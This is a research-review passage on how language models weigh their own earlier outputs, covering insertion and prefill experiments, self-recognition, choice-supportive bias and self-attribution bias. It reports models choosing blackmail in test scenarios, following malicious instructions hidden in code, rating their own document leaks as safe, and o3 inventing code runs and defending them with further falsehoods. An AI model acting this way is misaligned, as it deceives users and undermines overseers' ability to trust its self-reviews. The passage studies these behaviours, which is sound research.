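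Recovery also depends on how the earlier text is written. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase kept the content but lost most expressions of doubt. The models then expressed doubt in about 8% of their next sentences, compared with 15% in unaltered reasoning, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. The models may have been copying the confident style, and they may also have taken it as a sign that the writer knew the answer, which is the inference behind the confound.

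None of these insertion tests included a base model, so they do not show how much doubt comes from pretraining. Li and Goyal (2025) provide the closest comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They interrupted a model's reasoning with part of its own reasoning about another question and measured how often it still solved the original problem. Across 15 released models, those trained with reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, recovered in 80% of cases on shared mathematics problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its reasoning recovered in 95%.

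Released models differ in many ways besides the type of training, so Li and Goyal also ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, a strong solver that recovered in only 33% of cases. Although all the solutions were correct, the fine-tuned models recovered less often than those trained on solutions from other teacher models. Further SFT did not help. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems then raised recovery by between 15.3% and 28.9%, which closed the gap, and raised benchmark scores by between 5.4% and 7.6%.

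This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach recovery that SFT on correct solutions does not. It doesn't establish that on-policy sampling was responsible, because the reinforcement learning also let the models learn from failed attempts. It also doesn't show that the models had stopped treating their earlier steps as evidence. In the tests on released models, keeping the opening paragraph of the original reasoning, which usually restates the question, raised average recovery above 83.5% for all but two models. Much of the difficulty was apparently keeping track of which question to answer.

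### Text the model could have written

Inserted text may also make models look more sceptical of their own steps than they are. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in fictional scenarios where the model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They added sentences to the model's reasoning that might discourage these actions, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. The added sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, whether they were written by hand, by other models or by the same model in a different run.

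They also asked the model to continue from the same point many times and selected continuations that expressed the intended meaning. These continuations had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. The sentences from other runs came from the same model, so how well a sentence fits the preceding text seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it. The model may correct or ignore a sentence that fits poorly. In von Recum and colleagues' study, models sometimes wrote "Wait" even after a correct step supplied by another model.

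A model that is not misled by a planted error might therefore still accept an error of its own that reads naturally. However, the evidence comes from decisions rather than mathematics. A matching sentence could also have more influence simply because it is easier to build on. The sentences were selected for similar meaning, but they may still have differed in how forcefully they made their point.

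Another experiment in the same study comes closer to the confound. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it, then moved the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the influence usually built up gradually. The hint was therefore affecting the model through reasoning that looked like its own, even though the hint was not in the prompt. Hinted solutions also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. However, each step may have seemed plausible on its merits, so the model need not have inferred that whoever wrote the steps knew something.

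### Starting from a real mistake

Testing a model on its own errors avoids the problem of fit. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such a test on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers kept the first 15% of a failed attempt and had the same model finish it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started afresh, including for QwQ-32B. The test used only ten questions per model. It probably understates how much an early mistake lowers accuracy, because some of the failed attempts may have gone wrong only after the first 15%.

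Ordinary RLVR gives a good model little practice with flawed starts. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of 16-attempt training groups contain only successes and provide no learning signal. To address this, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, started attempts partway through rare failures. They chose 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved. For each problem, they cut a failed attempt at the point where the model would recover about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there.

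The trained model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, whereas ordinary RLVR on the same problems reached only 40.7%. The model also recovered better from misleading openings, which supports the theory's claim that training must cover the histories in which the model needs to correct itself. But it benefited less from correct openings, understandably, because every opening in its training came from a failed attempt, while at most 5.5% of its normal attempts at these problems failed. Like the data for SFT on successful revisions alone, its training data exaggerated how often the earlier work was wrong.

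Doubting an earlier step does little by itself to help a model with problems beyond its ability. Yang, Bai and colleagues collected 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared each failed attempt with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from the wrong step, and equally often when the step was deleted and it tried again. Success rose to 1.56% when it continued from the replacement, and the number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. When the model wrote replacements without the reference solution, success was 0.17%.

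Removing the faulty step did not show the model what to do next, so the researchers trained it on each failed attempt up to the error, followed by a replacement for that step, and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems rose by nearly 14%. The replacements came from a version of the model that could see a solution, so imitating them risks teaching the model to sound certain where it should be guessing. The later reinforcement learning could penalise such guesses when they led to wrong answers.

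By contrast, in the 34 cases from Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a stronger model always succeeded when it started just before an error and always failed when it started just after it. The model could solve the rest of the problem, so at most it lacked the ability to notice the error. The experiment did not record the probability the model assigned to the faulty step being correct, so it cannot show whether the model believed the step or merely continued from it.

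## Whether trained models can tell their own words from others'

A model that discounts its own guesses but still learns from what users write must update differently on identical text depending on who wrote it, so it needs a signal that shows who did. Ortega and colleagues suggest using different symbols for a token the model generated and the same token from someone else. Three binary tokens can form 2³ = 8 different histories. Marking the source of each token raises that to 4³ = 64, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each. Nobody knows in advance who will produce which words of a conversation, so training has to cover every token in both forms. A model that cannot tell the two forms apart has to compromise between the two ways of updating, as in the prize-or-frog game with unlabelled records from two players.

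### A copy of the command

The brain uses a signal of this kind. When it issues a movement command, it sends a copy, called an efference copy or corollary discharge, to its sensory systems. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), this copy lets the brain damp the input it expects the movement to cause, so whatever remains is more likely to come from outside. When the mechanism fails, people may not recognise their own part in an outcome, or may attribute outside events to themselves.

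A language model has no such copy. A program outside the network draws each token, and the network then processes it exactly as it would if someone else had put it in the same place. The model has to infer authorship from the text. It can use the labels that mark whose turn it is and estimate how likely it would have been to write those words.

The second clue doesn't help an ideal base model. If a model predicts human text perfectly and samples from its predictions at temperature 1, it produces each passage exactly as often as people do. In the earlier example with twenty possible authors, informed people write "Maxwell" for about one paper in twenty, because Maxwell wrote about one in twenty. A model that guesses among the twenty names also writes "Maxwell" one time in twenty. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether it came from an informed person, whose statement is good evidence,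 or from the model, whose statement is not.

A model can recognise its writing only if it writes differently from other authors, as models do after post-training. The average evidence per token is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the other author's. If that is 0.1 nats, thirty tokens favour the true author by about 20 to 1, but one token by only 1.1 to 1. A model might therefore recognise a paragraph by its style but have almost no evidence about who wrote a one-word answer.

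G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognize its own writing by showing it one-sentence news summaries and asking whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human-written ones. But it was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries. It also denied writing its own summaries when G. had sampled them at temperatures of 2.5 or more, which makes the wording erratic. The model seems to judge whether it could plausibly have written a text, which is all it can judge from the text alone.

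The predictability of a text does not fully explain whether a model claims to have written it. Llama predicted famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence with great confidence, yet correctly denied having written them. Models' ability to recognise their own text may also not be general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes the evidence as contested, citing two earlier studies that reported above-chance recognition and another that found ten models rarely beat chance.

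### The label on the turn

Chat software labels each message with a role, usually system, user or assistant. In ordinary on-policy training, the model writes all of the assistant messages and none of the others. By relying on these labels, a model could therefore learn to discount the assistant's statements and trust the user's without recognising its own style.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how the role label on a message affects 25 open-weight chat models. They placed the same short description in an assistant, user or system message and compared the models' internal activity. In 13 models, the activity for the user and system versions was more alike than either was to the activity for the assistant version. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index. When asked who had written the message, seven models could recognise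 text in their own role, and all seven had the self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would have the self-index by chance about once in 250 times.

The researchers then edited the models' internal activity along eight directions per layer. When they gave the assistant's message the values of a user message along those directions, all six edited models nearly stopped claiming to have written the assistant's message. The opposite edit made the models more likely to claim they had written a user's message, though the size of the effect varied widely.

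The edits also changed behaviour in a game where the models were not asked about authorship. The writer of a message said they had chosen a secret number. The model should have waited for the user to guess if the message was in the assistant's turn, and guessed if it was in the user's turn. Whenever an edit changed the model's role, it did so in the predicted direction. So at least some models use the label to work out who is supposed to know something, which is close to what the two update rules require. The game did not test whether models trust a factual claim less when it is labelled as their own.

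The other 12 models have no self-index, but they may still distinguish between roles. A model passes the test only if it represents the assistant's messages differently from two other kinds of message that it represents similarly. A model that represents all three roles as equally different would fail but could still apply a separate rule to each.

The signal can also depend on minor formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and had the model answer directly, the probability that it claimed a message it had written fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model reasoned first, it still claimed 63% of its messages without the block.

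A role label shows whose turn a piece of text appears in, but not necessarily who wrote it. Users and developers can write the start of the assistant's reply, which is called a prefill. If they use it to supply a fact they have checked, the model should trust it, but a model that relies on the label would discount it as its own output. The opposite error occurs when an agent saves a guess to a file and later opens the file, because the guess is now labelled as a tool's output and the same model would treat it as outside evidence.

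### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for recognition that does not depend on the label, using the entropy of a model's next-token predictions:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats for an even choice between two. On its own chat replies, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats. On ordinary web pages it was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

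The texts in that comparison differ in subject and format as well as author. For a fairer test, Asvin G. and Lindsey collected answers to the same 20 questions from Llama and four other instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without chat formatting. The gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap on the same texts.

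The researchers repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This rules out the explanation that Llama's answers were just plainer in style and easier to predict.

Asvin G. and Lindsey summarise the effect as entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. The absolute differences in the matched comparisons are small. They were close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A small difference can still be a large ratio when both values are low. For example, a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 nats is fourfold.

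Part of the explanation is surprise, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to a token before seeing it. A model's own tokens tend to surprise it less than another writer's do. To measure the effect, the researchers fixed a context, added one token at a time from different parts of the predicted distribution, and recorded how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If *S* is the token's surprise, *H* the entropy before it and Δ*H* the change, the results roughly followed

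Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + β.

On average, a token sampled from the model has a surprise equal to *H*, so the first term averages to about zero. The sensitivity *a* was similar for the base model on web text and for the instruction-tuned model both on web text and in a chat. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in a chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. However, the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, which may narrow down what follows more than a word in the middle of a web page does.

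Llama's internal representation of surprise also affects its output. When Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the model's internal activity towards low surprise, its output entropy fell, and when they pushed it towards high surprise, the entropy rose. Pushing along the direction that represents entropy itself had almost no effect.

They also compared Llama's internal activity in conversations where the assistant's turns were either its own or another model's, in the same formatting. The directions that represent surprise and entropy in one case were nearly perpendicular to those in the other. The network therefore processes its own text differently, and not only because that text is easier to predict.

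### Recognition without on-policy training

The developer of the OLMo-3 family released checkpoints from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when this recognition appears. The 32-billion-parameter model went through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally RLVR. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on other models' text.

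| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a slightly wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

SFT produced the effect only under the "assistant" label. DPO extended it to the other formats, and RLVR modestly widened the gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey classify both SFT and DPO as off-policy, so a model does not need to train on its own samples to recognise them. They suggest that SFT makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own text there contains fewer surprises, which lowers entropy further. They leave open whether on-policy reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of recognition. The OLMo results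 cannot settle this because RLVR started from a model that already had the ability.

All 25 models that Li and colleagues studied had trained on chat-formatted data, yet 12 had no self-index. Qwen3.8-27B had one, while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture did not, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues conjecture that it comes from reinforcement learning on agent tasks, because an agent does better if it keeps its own records apart from everything else it reads. They did not compare checkpoints from before and after such training. The two studies also measured different things, since Li and colleagues relabeled the same text and the OLMo comparison used different texts under the same label.

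SFT may even teach a model to give its own statements too much weight as evidence. The example answers usually come from writers who knew the facts, so a model could learn both to recognise the assistant's statements and to trust them more than anyone else's. On-policy training with an informative reward can correct this excess trust while preserving the model's ability to recognise the assistant's statements.

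### Whether lower entropy means more trust

Lower entropy shows that a model responds differently to its own text, but not that it discounts what the text claims. The model could equally be trusting those claims too much. Suppose it has guessed "Maxwell" and must then forecast which of the twenty names is on the title page. If it discounts the guess, each name keeps a probability of 5% and the forecast's entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats. If it believes the guess, Maxwell gets 95%, the other names share 5%, and the entropy is 0.35 nats. Excess trust would therefore produce the lower entropy found in the experiments.

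Another, harmless explanation is that a model can usually predict its own next words better than another writer's, because it will choose them itself. It may be certain that the next sentence will mention Maxwell again, for consistency, without being certain that Maxwell wrote the paper. Next-token entropy mixes these two kinds of certainty. The 20 questions in the five-model comparison cannot separate them, because they were about topics such as how aeroplanes stay in the air, where little depends on a hidden fact that an informed author would know.

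The base model's results are easier to interpret. A model that cannot distinguish its own text from other people's has to apply the same rule to both, so the confound would predict the base model's lack of a gap. A model that can recognize its own text could apply a different rule to it, but we cannot tell from its entropy which rule it uses.

The link between surprise and entropy could also strengthen a delusion. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled from the base model at temperature 1, entropy stayed roughly flat as the text grew. At lower temperatures it declined steadily, so the model became more certain as it wrote, although it received no new information from outside. But low-temperature text also tends to become repetitive, which would make the next word easier to predict without changing the model's beliefs about the world.

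### Comparing a reply with an earlier plan

A model could also recognise its words by checking them against what it was about to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-training makes models settle on a topic more firmly. They gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining its appeal, and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight requests, the instruction-tuned model named fewer topics than the base model and chose its own most common topic more often.

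They then prefilled the reply with a few words about a particular topic, such as haggis. For all eight topics, the rest of the instruction-tuned model's reply had higher entropy when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe that topic. The base model showed the reverse. A likely reason is that the instruction-tuned model had planned to write about something else, while the base model had not yet chosen a topic and the prefill gave it one.

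In a further test, the researchers warned Llama in the system prompt that they might have written the start of its reply, and asked it to say after finishing whether they had. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the request about haggis. Llama then no longer judged a prefill about haggis to be foreign. In the five cases where Llama had reliably detected the prefill, the probability of it doing so fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight domains, the reverse swap made Llama disown replies it had written freely.

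The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was finished, just before the verdict. It also had its full effect when they left out the part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions, and that part alone had no effect. Llama therefore reaches its explicit verdict through a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy, and appears to do so only when asked.

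The test does not establish that Llama remembers a plan, because replacing the stored results for the request also changes which question Llama appears to have received. A reply about pizza would seem out of place after a request to describe haggis, even to a reader who didn't know what the writer had intended.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. To make the word seem planned, Lindsey then kept the question the same but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the models' activity while they processed the original sentence, before the filled-in answer. The models then often accepted the word as intended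 and made up a reason for having thought of it.

The controls suggest that the model compared its answer with its earlier internal state. Planting an unrelated word's pattern did not have the same effect, and neither did planting the right pattern after the answer. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. Lindsey proposes that one part of the network represents the word in the reply, another represents what the model had been predicting, and an attention mechanism compares the two.

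Checking a word against the model's earlier prediction works well for random words because the model would almost never have chosen them. It helps much less with guesses. If twenty names are equally plausible, each is a poor match for the prediction, even the one that the program sampled. If the model had chosen Maxwell before writing, the name would match, but this would show only that the model had intended to say it. Similarly, people can't learn whether a remark was true by checking that it was what they meant to say.

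Related experiments ask models directly whether someone has planted a concept in their activity. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, while the base models Lindsey tested reported planted concepts no more often than they gave false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that detection was strongest when models played their post-trained assistant role. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can notice an anomaly without identifying it, and often name a common word such as "apple" instead. A model might therefore sense that a word is not its own without knowing what it would otherwise have written.

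### Prefills in larger models

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested stronger systems on more natural text. They asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They inserted an argument for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

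Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. With the most favourable prompting, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning, so the lower rates depend on the prompt as well as the model's ability to recognise its own text.

Detecting an insertion was largely separate from resisting it. Across models, the correlation between detection accuracy and how often they returned to their usual preference was 0.08. When Wang and colleagues inserted the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases. When they inserted an earlier turn, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything in 28%. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at detecting it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it.

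Resistance is the measure closest to discounting, since the model does not follow what its own turn appears to say. But a model can work out a preference again whenever someone asks, and its usual answer may outweigh the inserted argument. It has no usual answer for who wrote an unfamiliar paper, so it could return to independent games every time and still believe its own guess about Maxwell.

Models also rarely show this ability unprompted. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations with text from another source. Several models could tell original turns from replacements when asked, with Claude Opus 4.6 the most accurate. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model could still give the replacement text less weight without saying so.

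In longer records of agents fixing software, the models relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to say they had written successful attempts than failed ones. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to some messages also affected the models' answers. If the same judgement decides which update rule applies, a model that attributes its own wrong guess to someone else may treat it as the statement of a person who had reason to know. That would restore the factor that on-policy training was supposed to remove.

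## How strongly earlier answers still sway trained models

A model that recognises its own words might discount them or trust them more than anyone else's. Experimenters can test this by asking it the same question twice and varying whether it sees its first answer the second time. This test doesn't work on people, because they remember what they said, but a language model's only record of its first answer is the text in its context, which an experimenter can delete.

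### The same question twice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked for a final answer in a second prompt that either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also included invented advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

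On average across all the advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this greater attachment to a visible answer choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. They found it in three other models, including o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

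| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the first answer was visible | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | Not measured |

When a model has received no new information, it can reasonably keep its answer, but it shouldn't become more confident in it. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, the smaller Gemma's average confidence didn't change. With the answer visible, it ended 21 percentage points too high. Suppose its confidence was typically 75%, which is about its accuracy on these questions. A rise to 96% takes the odds from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, a factor of 8. Hearing the same answer from an independent informant who gets 89% of such questions right would justify an increase that large. If the model treated its own answer as an intervention, the factor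 would be 1, and its confidence would stay the same.

This measure of confidence is also the probability of giving the same answer again, so a model that had learned to be consistent would score high on it without believing the answer any more than before. The experiment therefore shows that the visible answer has a strong effect, but not how much of that effect comes from belief.

### Copying and authorship

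Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answers. They asked which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own right answer in 8.8%, so its response still depended on the question. This rules out simple copying, but not a weaker tendency to repeat earlier answers. Gemma might overcome that tendency when it is certain which number is even, but not when it has only a vague idea of a city's latitude.

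The model might also rely more on text in its context than on facts it learned in training. To check, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the first answer and the evidence were in context. Gemma still changed its first answer about half as often when that answer was visible (17.2%) as when it was not (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma therefore gave weight to its own answer but apparently none to the other model's, which is roughly the reverse of what a good reasoner would do. Another model's answer is at least partly independent evidence, while Gemma could work out everything in its own answer again from the question.

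But the new wording may have changed more than the answer's author. Telling a model that an answer's accuracy is unknown invites doubt, and an offer to change "your original answer" may read as a question about whether the model would still give that answer.

### Giving way when contradicted

The same models were far too easily swayed by disagreement. On a two-way question, advice that is right 50% of the time carries no information. But when the smaller Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched after contrary advice of this kind unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%. Across all levels of advice accuracy, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 10% too far. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible, since it can teach models to defer to others, but they did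 not test a model without it.

The two errors can mask each other. After contrary advice, Gemma was underconfident in its first answer by 0.30 when that answer was hidden and overconfident by only 0.09 when it was visible. Given blank advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. Given contrary advice, it changed its answer in 87.9% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was visible. Testing GPT-4o only with contrary advice would therefore show almost no attachment to its first answer.

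Models show a related bias when they describe options after choosing one. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this bias to training text that regularly praises the option someone chose. A model that infers from its own choice that an option is good is mistakenly treating its own output as evidence.

Fine-tuning on examples that required judgements to follow the stated facts, whichever option had been chosen, reduced the gap between the positive features models credited to chosen and rejected options. The gap fell from 0.12 to 0.01 in GPT-4o and from 0.057 to 0.006 in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This took only 2,500 examples, which suggests that the bias is easy to train away in a known format. The tests used the same kind of choice as the training, so they are weaker evidence about other situations.

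### One answer, a different question

A model that repeats itself may only be copying, but copying cannot so easily explain an effect on a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted a first answer in the model's own turn, then asked the second question. His measure, the coupling, is

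κ = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No),

where ℓ is the log-odds of answering yes. It is zero if the first answer makes no difference and positive if it pulls the second answer the same way. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so nothing else can account for the difference. In 21 of the models, changing that token moved the probability of a second "yes" by 0.06 to 0.22 on average, in one direction or the other. In the remaining model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, it moved by 0.71.

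Armstrong then looked for the signal inside the network. For each question, he subtracted the model's internal state after "No" from its state after "Yes". The differences had a large component in common, and he took their average as a single shared direction. To remove it, he replaced each internal state *h* with

*h* − ((*h* · *u*) − *m*) *u*,

where *u* is the shared direction scaled to length 1 and *m* is the typical value of *h* · *u* in ordinary text. Every state then has the same component along *u*, so that component can no longer carry the earlier answer forward. At most 17% of the coupling survived in any model, whereas removing a random direction left nearly all of it in most models.

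An earlier answer therefore influences the model through a single direction, but that direction also carries other information. Removing it reversed Qwen3-4B's answers to about a third of questions asked with no earlier answer present. Part of what the direction carries seems to be a general leaning towards yes or no.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Three of Armstrong's models were base models with instruction-tuned counterparts. He also added a fixed amount of the shared direction to each model's state and counted the questions whose answers moved the opposite way, as if an earlier "yes" had made a second "yes" less likely. Each table cell lists the base model first and the tuned model second.

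| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the probability of "yes" | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Pairs in which the first answer pulled the second the same way | 93% → 48% | 74% → 52% | 63% → 44% |
| Questions that moved the opposite way | 0% → 49% | 0% → 14% | 21% → 43% |

Earlier answers still influenced later ones after tuning. The average size of this influence fell in one pair of models, rose in another and stayed the same in the third, but its direction changed consistently. In the base models, an earlier "yes" mostly made another "yes" more likely, whatever the question, which looks like repetition. In the tuned models, the direction depended more on the question, as one would expect if a model draws conclusions from its first answer. For example, someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

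A later release built on the same Qwen3-4B base model fits this reading badly, because 96% of its questions moved the opposite way, which is nearly as indiscriminate as repetition. The effect also depended on the role the model was playing. Only 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the system prompt described it as an adult answering a survey, compared with 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The earlier release's 14% figure is also uncertain, because it varied by about 9 points between sets of questions. The comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of on-policy training.

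Much of this coupling may be correct. Armstrong's main prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly selected adult. If that adult has just said that most politicians are honest, it is reasonable to answer next that most politicians are trustworthy. The first answer has settled what sort of person is speaking, just as the novelist in the opening section settles the detective's name by writing it. Armstrong also found coupling in six models run with the assistant prompt. That may also be reasonable for questions such as whether chess is a sport, because the answer depends partly on how one uses the word, and a speaker should use it consistently. Questions about facts that the first answer could not have influenced would better test for the confound.

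Armstrong also inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. For each pair, at least one of the two inserted answers went against the model's preference. Earlier experiments with inserted reasoning suggest that models respond differently to text they would not have written, so the coupling could be larger or smaller after an answer the model generated itself.

### Judging their own work

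Developers often ask a coding agent to check its own work before anyone runs it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues compared how models rated the same action when it appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation and when it appeared in the model's own turn. In the second case, the model gave its rating either in that turn or in its next reply. Every model they tested showed what they call self-attribution bias, rating the action more leniently when it was in the model's own turn, in some settings but not in all.

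In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. When it saw its fixes in a user's message, in 99% of comparisons it rated a fix that passed the project's tests higher than one that failed. The figure fell to 89% when GPT-5 rated a fix in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92% when it rated the fix in the next reply. Ratings of failed fixes rose most, which is where misplaced trust in its own work would do the most damage, but ratings of good fixes were already high and had less room to rise.

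Models also tended to be more lenient about security risks in their own earlier actions. In one setting, models that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code were five times as likely to approve the resulting fix when it appeared as their own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large shifts towards greater severity were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards leniency.

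The same model spotted the same problems in a fresh conversation, so it did not make these errors for lack of knowledge. The confound is one possible explanation. People who submit a fix have usually checked it, and people who forward a document usually think they are allowed to, so the fact that someone did either is evidence that it was safe. A model that treats its own act as the same kind of evidence will rate the act as safer than it would from the content alone.

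But the bias was strongest when the model had written the work itself. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 fixes and remained 99% accurate even when they appeared in its own turn. Sonnet may simply be the better judge, but when Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's fixes, scores were again inflated mostly when a model rated its own. Results were mixed for essays that someone else had written, with seven of ten models judging them more harshly when the essays appeared in their own turn.

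The entropy experiments did not show whether models that recognise their own text discount it or trust it too much. At least when models judge their own actions, recognition seems to go with extra trust, which is the opposite of what an ideal on-policy learner would do.

Telling the model who wrote an action had little effect. When a fix appeared in a user's message, ratings differed by less than half a point out of ten among prompts that attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, however, attributing the answer to another model removed the bias. Both results make sense if the bias depends on text appearing in the model's own turn. Attributing that text to another model could then remove the bias, even though attributing text in a user's message to the model would not create it. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks also differ.

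Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could think before rating the security of code and found that more thinking did not consistently reduce the bias. They did not test base models, so their results show that the bias persists after post-training but not whether post-training increased or reduced it.

### Agents that read their own notes

An early mistake has more time to spread when an agent works for hours. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Gemini agent that played a Pokémon game and kept written goals and summaries of its progress. False statements about the game sometimes entered these notes, and the agent then pursued impossible goals. The report calls this "context poisoning".

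The agent's mistake may be only that it trusts its summary too much, although it looks like self-delusion because the agent wrote the false statements it later relied on. An agent that has lost the original record has good reason to trust its summary, as the earlier example of the deleted title page showed. Some of the false beliefs came from outside the game. The agent looked for an item called TEA, which exists in remakes of the game but not in the version it was playing. It had presumably learned of the item from text about the remakes, and would have been inclined to believe in it even without its notes.

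A model may also defend claims about work it never did. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it any way to run code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned the results, it tended to defend the claim with further false explanations, such as having miscopied a number.

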